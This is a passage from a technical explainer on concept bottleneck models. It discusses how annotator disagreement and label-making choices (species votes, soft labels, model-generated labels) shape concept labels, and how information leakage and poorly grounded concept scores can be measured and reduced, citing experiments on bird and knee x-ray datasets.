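With 18 matches, the four labellers use one key, and with 10 they use two unrelated keys and the test fails, as it should. With 15, the ratio is above 3 and the test passes, although the labellers clearly belong to two pairs. In general, if two groups of equal size use keys that differ on a share *q* of the photographs, the ratio is (1 − q) / q, which falls below 3 only when *q* is more than a quarter. An anthropologist may be content to call this a shared culture, but disagreement over a fifth of the labels is a problem for a builder. The builder should also check the second factor, because people with different keys have loadings of opposite sign on it.

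If one group is larger, the smaller group's variant looks like ignorance in the analysis. If two more labellers answer like Carla and Dev, and there are still 15 matches between the groups, the ratio rises to 5.2. The four labellers in the majority then have an estimated competence of 0.87, while Elif and Finn have 0.71, even though everyone applies their own key equally well. A team that dropped the labellers with the lowest estimates would remove the people whose disagreement it needed to know about.

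Repeat agreement distinguishes a careless labeller from Elif and Finn. All three would have low competence scores, but the careless labeller would contradict her earlier answers, while Elif and Finn would repeat theirs as reliably as anyone. The repeats need to come from a later session.

About half the photographs should show the concept. If only one bird in twenty has a long beak, two labellers who answer "no" to everything will match perfectly, and the analysis will treat them as fully competent. The photographs should also be similar in difficulty, since the method assumes that a person's competence is the same on every question. A mixture of obvious and borderline beaks violates this assumption, and the obvious ones raise everyone's agreement. Twenty photographs are enough to illustrate the method but too few to base a decision on. When two people match about half the time, chance alone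 moves their corrected score by roughly 0.22 in either direction with 20 photographs, and by 0.10 with 100.

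## Turning people's judgments into concept labels

A CBM trains on one number for each concept in each example. When several people judge the same photograph, a team has to convert their answers into that number, and the conversion can keep the disagreement, average it or remove it. If the team discards the individual answers, nobody can tell from the labels who disagreed with whom.

### Making the bird labels

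CUB, the bird dataset Koh and colleagues used in their experiments, is the standard dataset for studying CBMs. Caltech lists 312 yes-or-no attributes for each of the dataset's 11,788 photographs, or almost 3.7 million answers in total. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues used workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to filter the images and annotations. According to Koh and colleagues, each answer came from a single worker who was not a birding expert. Workers also rated their certainty on a scale from 1 to 4.

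With one answer per photograph, we cannot calculate how often two people agree about the same bird. Koh and colleagues could still see that answers varied within a species, and they removed the variation by majority vote. If more than half the photographs of a species had the label "black wing", they gave that label to every photograph of the species. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote.

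The vote is very effective against careless mistakes. A species has about 59 photographs on average, and if each worker independently makes a mistake 20% of the time, the chance that most of the 59 answers are wrong is less than one in a million. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also applies the vote because the original labels are so noisy, but warns that it can make a model less fair.

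However, the vote is taken across photographs of a species rather than across people judging the same photograph, so it also removes real differences between birds. Suppose 35 of a species' 59 photographs show red males and 24 show brown females, and every worker answers correctly. After the vote, all 59 birds are labeled "red", which is wrong for 41% of them. A user who corrects a female's label from "red" to "not red" is right about the bird but contradicts the training data. Koh and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions for sex, age and hidden parts, but consider the approximation mostly true for this dataset.

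The vote can also delete a feature that most workers saw. If 45% of the workers call a species' belly red, 40% call it rufous and 15% call it brown, no colour has a majority. The labels then give the species neither a red nor a rufous belly, although 85% of the workers saw a reddish one. Merging red and rufous before the vote would have kept the reddish belly in the labels.

Hidden body parts get contradictory labels. In training, a bird whose belly is hidden behind a branch is still labelled with its species' belly colour, so the model learns to predict a colour that the image doesn't show. But when Koh and colleagues simulated corrections, they used the dataset's record of which parts are visible to set every concept about a hidden part to "absent". Neither stage has a label for "can't tell".

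Certainty ratings don't solve the problem, because one worker can be certain that a belly is red while another is just as certain that it is rufous. Saralajew and colleagues found that leaving out the less certain answers barely improved the match between photograph labels and species labels. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the ratings to simulate labelling errors, adding noise with probability 0.1 where the worker gave the top rating of 4, 0.2 for a rating of 3, and so on. With this noise, an ordinary CBM named the species correctly 73.3% of the time, and a training loss designed to tolerate wrong labels raised this to 79.3%. This approach is useful if uncertain answers are mistakes.

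The knee x-ray labels also leave out some disagreement, even though experts read the x-rays. A third radiologist reviewed a severity grade only if the first two disagreed about whether it was at least 2, or about how the knee had changed over time. Otherwise the more senior reader's grade stood, so if one reader gave a 3 and the other a 4, the label could be whichever grade the senior reader chose.

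### What each kind of label teaches the model

Suppose *m* people judge whether a concept applies to a photograph, and c_a is 1 if person *a* says yes and 0 otherwise. The share who say yes is

q = (1/m) · Σ c_a.

Models usually learn yes-or-no concepts with a cross-entropy loss. For a score *p* and a target *t*, it is

ℓ(p, t) = −t · log p − (1 − t) · log(1 − p),

which is smallest when *p* equals *t*. The choice of target therefore decides which score the model tries to give.

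| Design | Training target | Score for a photograph on which 60% say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 if q is above ½, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Soft label | q | 0.6 |
| One predictor per person | c_a, for that person's predictor | That person's own answer |
| One predictor per group | The share of yes answers within the group | The group's typical answer |
| Shared predictor with personal adjustment | c_a, with person *a*'s answers to a few questions as extra input | An estimate of that person's answer |

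Training on every individual answer isn't enough to preserve the differences between people. The loss is linear in the target, so summing it over the *m* people gives m · ℓ(p, q), which is *m* times the loss for the soft label. A single predictor trained on all the raw answers therefore learns the average. To learn how people differ, it needs either a separate output for each person or group, or information about who gave each answer.

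A predictor for one person needs many labels from that person, so it can't be used for new users. Group predictors pool labels, but the team must know which group a user belongs to. Personal adjustment needs only a few answers from a new user, but it works only if those answers help predict the person's other judgments.

Soft labels are the simplest alternative to a majority vote, but they are imprecise when the panel is small. If the true share is 0.6, the label is typically off by 0.22 with five labellers and by 0.05 with a hundred. A soft label can also come from one person's stated certainty, as in a later relabelling of some of the bird photographs, but then it doesn't measure whether other people would agree.

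### Six people out of ten

Suppose ten people look at a photograph and six say the bird has a long beak. The soft label is 0.6, but at least three situations could have produced it.

| | Everyone wavers | Two firm groups | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people answer | Each says yes 60% of the time | Six always say yes, four always say no | Four always say yes, two always say no, four answer at random |
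| Expected soft label | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected number who repeat their answer later | 5.2 | 10 | 8 |
| Squared error of a score of 0.6 for everyone | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Squared error of the best score for each person | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 |

Asking the same people again tells these situations apart. If everyone wavers, the chance that all ten repeat their first answers is only about one in 840. If *R* is the rate at which people repeat their answers, the share of the variation that comes from stable differences between people is

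1 − (1 − R) / (2q(1 − q)).

This gives 0% when everyone wavers, 100% for the two firm groups and 58% for the mixture. It is also the largest share of the squared error a personalised score could remove. One photograph gives only a rough estimate of *R*, so a team should average over many photographs with similar values of *q*.

If everyone wavers, 0.6 is a reasonable score for every user, and separate predictors would not help. The team could show a larger photograph or a side view, or replace the judgment with a measurement. If none of these helps, the model should report the uncertainty.

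If there are two firm groups, 0.6 doesn't describe anyone's opinion. A thousand more labellers would still give about 0.6, and a majority label would contradict four users in ten. The team needs to find out what each group means by "long beak". Perhaps six people compare the beak with the head and four compare it with the body. The team could then replace "long beak" with two concepts, "beak longer than head" and "beak long for the body", teach all users one definition, or give each group its own predictor. In the mixed case, it makes sense to clarify the photograph or the question first, then see whether the four undecided people join one of the groups.

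### Predicting disagreement

Collecting repeated judgments is expensive, so it would help to know in advance which examples people will disagree about. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict disagreement about which values lie behind written arguments. One argument in their data, for example, favours a multi-party political system because it would bring in new ideas. One reader may connect this with universalism, another with achievement and personal security. The researchers took labels for eight values from the four annotators who had the most arguments in common, and called an argument subjective for a value if the four did not all give the same label.

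They compared two approaches. One predicted each annotator's label and checked whether the predictions differed. The other trained a model directly on whether the annotators had disagreed. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flagged cases that were subjective with the share of subjective cases that the model found, and 1 is perfect.

| Approach | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| A separate model for each annotator | 0.36 |
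| A shared model with a separate output for each annotator | 0.25 |
| One model that receives the annotator's ID | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| Direct prediction of disagreement | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 |

Models that predicted each annotator's label did worse than guessing. They found only 22% to 40% of the subjective cases, which suggests that they mostly predicted the same label for all four annotators. The comparison with direct prediction was not quite fair, because Homayounirad and colleagues balanced the training data only for direct prediction, by paraphrasing examples of the rarer class. They couldn't do this for the individual models because each argument had labels for several values at once. The experiment also had only four annotators, so it is weak evidence that individual models fail in general.

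Direct prediction could help a team decide which examples to send to more labellers, one of the uses Homayounirad and colleagues suggest. But it doesn't show which answer a given user would choose, so it can't supply that user's concept scores.

### Adjusting to a person with a few questions

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tried to predict individual people's answers. They had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly posts from the social network X expressed each of 19 values, such as humility and tradition, on a scale from 0 to 6. After training and a short test, each person rated 30 of the 5,211 posts. Everyone also answered the same 25 calibration questions, each about one value in one post.

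The researchers chose these questions using a pilot study in which 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values. They used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in how the raters differed, and 25 patterns accounted for 86% of the variation. For each pattern, they picked the pair of post and value that showed it most strongly.

To predict a new rating, Epstein and colleagues first fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on average ratings of the 600 posts that people agreed on most. A separate statistical model for each value then combined GPT-4o's estimates with the person's 25 answers. The table shows how closely various sources matched one person's ranking of the 19 values, measured by rank correlation and averaged over posts not used in training.

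| Compared with one person's ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on average ratings | 0.294 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o adjusted to the person | 0.334 |

Epstein and colleagues emphasise that the last figure is 66% higher than the agreement between two people. That agreement is easy to exceed, because an average rating lacks the other person's quirks. Of the total gain of 0.133, 0.093 came from predicting the average better and only 0.040 from the personal adjustment. Part of that 0.040 may come from additional training data, since the adjustment models learned from ratings of 3,000 posts, five times as many as the fine-tuned GPT-4o did.

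The correlations are low partly because of how the measure works. Most posts express few values. If two people each rate one value 1 and the rest 0, but pick different values, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree on the other 17. Epstein and colleagues also exclude cases where someone rated every value 0, which leaves out cases where both people agreed that a post expresses none of the values. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the size of the correlations.

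Some of the disagreement appears to be systematic. For 8 of the 19 values, how much a person held the value predicted how strongly that person saw it in posts. The adjustment also changed the predictions most for the values that people disagreed about most, with humility at the top. The experiment can't show whether the calibration lasts, because people answered everything in a single session.

### From values to beaks and x-rays

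Neither study used images, and there is reason to expect different results with them. People's concepts differ most when they are abstract and evaluative, as values are, so values leave more personal variation to learn. For a visual concept like "black wing", a predictor of the average answer may already be close to everyone's answer.

For some visual concepts, on the other hand, calibration could be easier than it was for values. If people differ only in how long a beak must be to count as long, a model can estimate the ratio *r* of beak to head and learn each user's cutoff *t*. The chance of a yes would be

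1 / (1 + exp(−(r − t) / s)),

where *s* sets how much the user wavers near the cutoff. Five well-chosen photographs would narrow the possible range for *t* to 1/32 of its original width, as long as the user answers consistently. But a person's cutoff for beaks reveals little about where that person divides red from rufous. At five questions each, all 112 bird attributes would take 560 questions, so a team would have to save calibration for the few concepts that split its users. Whether this works for images is still an open question.

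In medicine, matching the user may be the wrong goal. If a radiologist regularly overlooks slight narrowing of the joint space, a model calibrated to her answers will overlook it too, instead of catching her error. Where a profession has a standard, the labels should follow it, and a few calibration questions would be better used to show users where they depart from it.

### Labels from models

Because human labels are expensive, many builders now have a language model propose the concepts and a vision model label the images. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared such labels with existing reference labels on three datasets: one of computer-generated shapes, one of celebrity faces, and CUB.

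They tested three sources of labels. CLIP measures how well an image matches a phrase, Grounding DINO detects objects that a phrase describes, and LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language model, answers yes-or-no questions. In the table, precision is the share of the model's yes labels that are also yes in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's yes labels that the model also labels yes.

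| Label source | Shapes (precision, recall) | Faces (precision, recall) | Birds (precision, recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

Debole and colleagues describe their references as expert annotations, but the bird labels came from crowdworkers and a vote. The high scores for birds may also have little to do with the images, because the question to LLaVA began by naming the class and the model could answer from what it knew about the species. The 112 attributes are the ones left after the species vote, so the reference labels probably don't vary within a species either, and a model that gave the typical attributes of each species would score well.

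Debole and colleagues suspect that the models scored low on shapes because they were trained on few such artificial images. But the low scores may reflect unclear labels rather than poor vision. The concepts include eight sizes from "miniscule" to "enormous", with "slightly big" and "very big" among them, and neither a model nor a person could work out from the words alone which size each one refers to. A person who hadn't seen the whole range might do badly as well.

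Poor concept labels often had little effect on the final predictions. On the face images, where the task was to predict gender, all the models had an F1 of at least 0.95. Their concept scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.75 for the CBM trained on human labels and 0.32 to 0.51 for those trained on model labels. Guessing usually scores about 0.5 on this measure, and several of the published concept scores are far below that, so it is safer to use them as a ranking than as absolute values.

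Debole and colleagues also checked for leakage by predicting the answer from the concepts that should reveal least about it. If the model's concept scores predicted the answer better than the reference labels did, the scores contained extra information. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage on the faces was 0.41 for the CBM trained on human labels and 0.99 for the one trained on LLaVA's. On the birds, the model trained on human labels leaked more than the others, at 0.10 compared with 0.01 to 0.02, so human labels do not always reduce leakage.

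These label sources were small even in 2025, and stronger models make fewer mistakes of some kinds. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared the object detector OWLv2 with GPT-4o on 236 pairs of phrases, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee". GPT-4o ranked the correct phrase higher in 83% of pairs and OWLv2 in 54%, barely better than chance. The detector accepted 97% of the wrong phrases because the objects they named, such as the dog and the frisbee, were in the image. GPT-4o had an advantage because it had written the phrases, though it wasn't given the captions when it judged the images.

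### Concepts that nobody asked about

A larger model doesn't help with concepts it is never used to look for. Shi and colleagues had a language model list concepts for each class, then used OWLv2 to look only for the concepts on the list for the image's class, and labelled all others as absent. The list for the tench, a fish, might include a pond, a net and a rod. If the angler in the photograph is wearing a hat but "hat" isn't on the list, the photograph is labelled "no hat". On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a list had about 17 of the 892 concepts in the vocabulary, so roughly 98% of the labels for each photograph marked a concept as absent without a check.

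Shi and colleagues then had people check 453 image-concept pairs from 151 images. Of the checked concepts that OWLv2 had detected, 90.7% were present. The researchers also sampled concepts outside the lists to which the trained model had given high scores, and 72.9% of those were present. This shows that a concept can be present in an image even if nobody was asked about it, but the percentage doesn't extend to all unlisted concepts, because the sample contained only high-scoring ones.

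The remedy is to leave unasked concepts out of the loss. If w_ij is 1 when a person or a model has checked concept *j* in image *i*, and 0 otherwise, the concept loss becomes

Σ w_ij · ℓ(p_ij, c_ij).

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this masked loss hardly changed the accuracy, which was 81.4% compared with 81.9% when unasked concepts counted as absent. But it raised many concept scores, with another 106 unlisted concepts per image scoring above 0.5 on average. Shi and colleagues recommend the masked loss when labels are incomplete, although they note that the higher scores don't prove that the concepts are present.

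Filling in zeros is older than automatic labelling. In the knee data, radiologists assessed findings such as bone spurs only in patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point. Following earlier work, Koh and colleagues set those findings to zero for everyone else. The concepts therefore could not distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades.

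Class-specific lists also make concept labels partly reveal the class, because "net" can be marked present only in a class whose list includes it. The species vote in CUB and the class name in LLaVA's question have the same effect. A team that wants labels based on the image should ask about every concept for every image, without telling the labeller, human or model, the class.

### Whose conception a model's labels express

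A model's label reflects the text and images in its training data, any later fine-tuning and the wording of the question, rather than any particular person's judgment. The evidence on whose understanding these labels represent is limited and mixed. In Durstewitz's word-association test, a model's answers were mostly closer to people's answers than people's answers were to each other. In the experiment by Epstein and colleagues, GPT-4o's answers matched people's less closely than people's answers matched one another's, until the researchers fine-tuned the model on American raters' averages. A model's answers can therefore be near the average on one task and further from it on another.

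The concept sets depend partly on chance. Shi and colleagues generated the vocabulary for CIFAR-100 five times with the same prompts. On average, two vocabularies shared 48% of the concepts that appeared in either, counting near-synonyms as matches. If the vocabularies were equally long, about a third of each had no match in the other. Some generated concepts make no sense, such as "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse", which Debole and colleagues found in published concept sets for recognising birds.

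Comparing a model's labels with a single reference set, as Debole and colleagues did, measures how well they match that set, but not whose idea of the concept they reflect. To find that out, a team has to compare the labels with those of each group of users separately. Suppose two groups of birders judge whether the bird in each of 100 borderline photographs has a long beak, and the model agrees with one group on 92 and with the other on 71. The model's labels follow the first group's idea of a long beak more closely, and the second group will consider 29 of them wrong.

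## Checking what the concept scores carry

Even if every user agreed with every label, a concept score could measure something other than the concept it is named after. Training pushes the score for "long beak" to match the labels, and a model can match them without using the beak if something else in the photograph separates the long-beaked species from the rest. The score can also contain information about the species beyond the concept itself. Concept accuracy and task accuracy may be high despite either problem, so a builder needs other tests to detect them.

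### How two similar scores give away the species

Suppose a model has to tell apart two equally common species that both have long beaks, and "long beak" is its only concept. Every photograph has the label "yes", so the concept is no help and the model should be right half the time. But suppose the concept predictor *g* gives 0.81 to every photograph of the first species and 0.83 to every photograph of the second. If *s* is the score, the answer predictor *f* can compute the probability of the second species as

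1 / (1 + exp(−1000 · (s − 0.82))),

which is 0.00005 when *s* is 0.81 and 0.99995 when it is 0.83. The model then names every bird correctly. Its concept accuracy is also 100%, because both scores count as "yes".

Joint training favours this arrangement. Giving the two species different scores, rather than 0.82 for both, raises the average concept loss by only 0.00007 and cuts the task loss from 0.69 to almost zero. Equal scores would give a lower total loss only if the weight λ on the concept loss were above 9,000. Sequential training doesn't reward different scores, but *f* can still use any difference that exists. An independently trained *f* learns from the concept labels, which are all "yes" here, so it doesn't learn to use the difference.

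The hidden information can also cause errors when users correct the concepts. Suppose a user looks at a bird of the first species, rightly sees a long beak and sets the concept to "yes". The rule that Koh and colleagues used changes "yes" to the 95th percentile of the training scores, which is 0.83. The model had named the right species before the correction, but now it names the second species.

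Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing *A* tells us about *B*. Let C_i be the label for concept *i*, Ĉ_i the model's score for it and *Y* the answer. There are two kinds of leakage:

- task leakage: I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)
- leakage between concepts: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j), where *j* is another concept.

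In the example, the label carries no information about the species, and the score carries one bit, which is enough to distinguish between two species. We can only estimate these quantities for real models, and Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for doing so in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*.

Rounding each score to yes or no removes the difference between 0.81 and 0.83, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage still occurs, though more weakly, when concepts are strictly yes or no. If a model with many concepts marks "hooked beak" as present in every photograph of a gull, whatever the beak looks like, the rounded scores still help to identify gulls.

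### The argument that there was never a bottleneck

Researchers noticed the problem within a year of the bird and x-ray experiments. As Espinosa Zarlenga recounts, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps in 2021 to see which parts of an image affected a concept score, and found that an accurate score can depend on features other than those of its concept. The same year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that graded scores let the answer predictor use information about other concepts or about the answer itself. Havasi and colleagues responded in 2022 with hard CBMs, whose answer predictor receives only yes-or-no concepts. They also explained that leakage arises when the concepts do not fully determine the answer.

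Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the problem to the training objective. The concept loss requires each score to contain all the information about its concept but does not prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, one score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

Their remedy, the minimal CBM, adds a third loss that predicts the score from the concept label. In practice, each raw score (its value before conversion to a probability) has a fixed target, such as +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and the loss penalises the squared distance from that target. A weight γ sets how strict the penalty is. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each raw score. In the two-species example, the scores 0.81 and 0.83 correspond to raw scores of 1.45 and 1.59.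 With this noise, even the best possible *f* would identify the species correctly only 53% of the time, and the penalty would also pull both raw scores towards 3.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties out of the concept set. They then calculated how much the model's internal scores reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond what the concept labels explained. The table compares an ordinary CBM with a minimal CBM at the strictest setting.

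| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first row is the clearest demonstration of leakage in this literature. The task was to name an object's shape from concepts that have little to do with shape, and the ordinary CBM was right 99.9% of the time. Two variants that restrict *f* to yes-or-no concepts were right only about 24% of the time, so most of the ordinary model's accuracy came from information that is not part of its concepts.

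The remedy was much less effective on CIFAR-10, where even the strictest penalty reduced leakage by less than one point. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot. The low figures for birds probably reflect the labels more than the model. Because of the species vote, the labels that were kept may nearly identify the species, and therefore all the properties that were left out.

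Almudévar and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy isn't a defect, because it reflects the model's reduced reliance on hidden information. An auditor may agree, but a model that identifies only one shape in four correctly is too inaccurate to deploy. The remedy's effect on corrections is a better argument for it. Correcting many concepts could make an ordinary CBM's answers worse, but it improved the minimal CBM's answers on the datasets where the concepts were informative.

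### The audit of the bird models

Saralajew and colleagues examined how much of the accuracy reported on CUB comes from concepts that a person could see. They first compared the labels from the species vote with what annotators had marked in the individual photographs. The two matched on about 82% of the image-concept pairs. In almost two thirds of the mismatches, the annotator had seen a property that the species label lists as absent.

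A concept predictor that reported what each photograph shows should therefore match the species labels about 82% of the time. The CBM in the audit matched them 94.8% of the time, but it matched the annotators' marks on only 81.1% of the pairs. A model could exceed 82% by classifying a wing correctly where a careless annotator did not. But if a bird's legs are out of the picture, a model can match the species label for leg colour only by inferring it from something else.

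The best classifier using only the annotators' marks identified the species correctly just 37.5% of the time, and using only the most certain marks lowered this accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the middle of a range rather than an upper limit, because the marks are noisy and a more accurate CBM could be using real visual evidence that the marks miss. They therefore tested where the extra accuracy came from.

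### Whether the answers come from the scores

A probe shows whether a model's answers depend on information that its user cannot see. The tester freezes the model, trains a simple new classifier to predict the species from the displayed scores alone, and compares the classifier's accuracy with the model's. Saralajew and colleagues did this for a jointly trained CBM and for a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a list of numbers. A CEM shows the user one score per concept, but its answer predictor receives the full lists.

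| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| CBM, photograph labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM, photograph labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The CEM was 7 to 15 points more accurate than its displayed scores can explain. A probe on the hidden lists recovered nearly all of the CEM's accuracy, so the lists contained the missing information and the probe was strong enough to find it. The CBM's gap was only 1 to 4 points, and part of it may be due to training its answer predictor together with the rest of the model.

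A small gap means that the answers come from the scores, but the scores may still contain more than the concepts. The scores of the CBM trained on photograph labels identified 57% of the species, or 52% after rounding, whereas the labels themselves identified only 37.5%. Some of the excess could be because the scores are less noisy than an annotator's marks. The rest must be information about the species that entered the scores in some other way.

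Saralajew and colleagues suspected that much of it came from parts of the photograph unrelated to the concept. A standard network computes every score from the whole image. They compared it with networks that compute each score from one small square patch. They trained all the networks on the concepts alone, then used a probe to measure how well the species could be predicted from the scores.

| What each score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
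|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting the scores to patches 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the image, cut species accuracy from 72% to 43%, close to what the annotators' marks support, while concept accuracy fell by only about five points. This suggests that most of the species information in the ordinary scores came from outside the patch.

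Some of the fall may have other causes, however. A small patch can't show the overall shape of a wing, so limiting the network to small patches removes real evidence as well as accidental clues. Swapping one network for another also changes more than the patch size. Saralajew and colleagues therefore offer the result as evidence about the mechanism, not as an exact measure of each cause's contribution.

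They also tested three other ways species information could enter the scores. The first was joint training on concepts and species, which raised the species accuracy of the 33-pixel model's scores from 43% to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The two-species example showed the same trade-off, with a much smaller loss of concept accuracy. The second was the overall strength of the network's internal response to an image, which raised many concept scores at once in a standard CBM. Holding that strength constant cut the model's species accuracy from 39.8% to 18.3%, and also fixing the overall size of each concept's weights cut it to 3.4%. The third was using the same internal features for all concepts, but this lowered both concept and species accuracy in their design, so it did not explain the extra accuracy.

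### Whether the scores depend on the right evidence

A concept score is grounded if it depends on the evidence a person would look at to judge the concept. Patches make this easy to check, because the tester knows which patch produced the score. Saralajew and colleagues counted how often that patch lay near the body part named in the concept.

| Part named in the concept | Trained on species labels | Trained on photograph labels |
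|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained on species labels, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. The head is a good clue to the species, and every photograph of a species has the same labels, so the head predicts all of them. Training on labels for individual photographs weakened this shortcut but did not remove it. These counts include only concepts that the annotator marked as present and the model also predicted, so they don't show which parts of the image the model uses when it predicts a concept that isn't there.

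Covering part of the image works as a test for models of any design. If the score for "red wing" depends on the wing, blurring the wing should lower the score more than blurring something else does. The comparison is essential because blurring any part of an image makes it unusual. The table gives the average fall in the score for the 33-pixel model and the CEM, both trained on species labels. The second and third rows come from subtracting the published differences.

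| Region blurred | 33-pixel model | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| The part named in the concept | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| An unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| A random region | 0.082 | 0.017 |

The columns use different scales, so values can only be compared within a column. In the 33-pixel model, blurring an unrelated part had about two thirds of the effect of blurring the part a concept describes. Much of the latter effect again came from the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring any other part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.135. In the CEM, blurring an unrelated part had 91% of the effect of blurring the right one, and both effects were tiny.

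Yet blurring the named part changed the species the CEM predicted in 19.4% of cases. A user comparing the concept scores before and after would have seen almost no difference and could not have told why the prediction had changed. Saralajew and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, masking part of the image changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 points. In the other, the scores kept 87% to 90% of their value after the concept's region was deleted.

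Saralajew and colleagues audited a single dataset. They tested whether the concept score responds to the thing a user would inspect, which corrections depend on, but did not test corrections themselves. They left out concepts such as overall size and main colour because these have no particular location.

### What an incomplete concept set costs

A concept set is complete if the input adds almost no information about the answer once the concepts are known, or I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. Whether CUB's concept set is complete depends on which concept labels are used. Espinosa Zarlenga calls it complete by construction, because the species vote gives each species its own combination of the 112 attributes. Saralajew and colleagues call it incomplete, because the labels for individual photographs identify only 37.5% of the species. Users correct scores according to what the photograph shows, so the 37.5%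 figure is the better guide to what their corrections can achieve.

If the concept set is incomplete, scores that contain only the concepts lack information that the task requires, so accuracy falls. A model that keeps its accuracy must be getting the missing information from somewhere else. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on only 22 of the bird concepts. An independently trained CBM named 47.6% of the species correctly, while a hybrid model with 500 unnamed units beside the 22 concepts named 73.3%. Concept accuracy was almost the same in both, so a user would not have noticed the difference from the concept scores.

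Espinosa Zarlenga argues that builders should accept some leakage in this situation and control it. He calls leakage benign if the model's representation of each concept has a part that a correction overwrites and a remainder that it leaves alone, and two conditions hold:

- Sufficiency: the remainders contain whatever the input says about the answer that the concepts do not.
- Localisation: the part that a correction overwrites tells the model as much about the answer as the true concept would. This fails if the remainder already contains the concept, because the correction then adds nothing.

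The leakage in the two-species example isn't benign, because the information about the species sits in the very number that a correction overwrites.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the error in the answer when all the concepts are set to their true labels:

L_int = Σ L_Y(f(g(x with every concept set to c)), y).

During training, *f* then receives correct concept values alongside the remainder. The easiest way for it to reduce the loss is to use the concepts for the information they are meant to carry and the remainder for everything else. The hybrid model hardly responded to corrections when trained without this loss, but when trained with it, accuracy rose as more concepts were corrected. The hybrid trained with the loss also weighted its concepts much like a CBM without the unnamed units. Of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species,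 these two models shared 4.3 on average, compared with 4.5 for two such CBMs from different training runs and 2.0 for a hybrid trained without the extra loss.

This refutes the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections. It is weaker evidence that the model is interpretable. Nearly 26 points of the hybrid's accuracy depend on 500 unnamed units, so its concepts can explain only part of what it does. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can do no better with an incomplete concept set. The simulated corrections are also optimistic because they used the species labels, which include attributes that a user could not see in the photograph.

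One of his experiments gives a reason not to rely on corrections alone. He trained an ordinary network with L_int but without any concept loss, treating some of its internal units as concept scores. Correcting those units improved the answers, although they matched the concepts much less well than a CBM's scores do. A model can thus respond properly to corrections even when the scores it displays beforehand are poor. Corrections can also fail when the inputs differ from the training data, a weakness that Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in current models in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*.

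Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage may be necessary, but want builders to find its source before crediting the model's accuracy to the concepts. This is easier when the extra information passes through an explicit side channel than when it leaks into the scores, because the builder can measure accuracy with and without the channel and tell users how often the answer depends on it.

### Concept frustration as a sign of a missing concept

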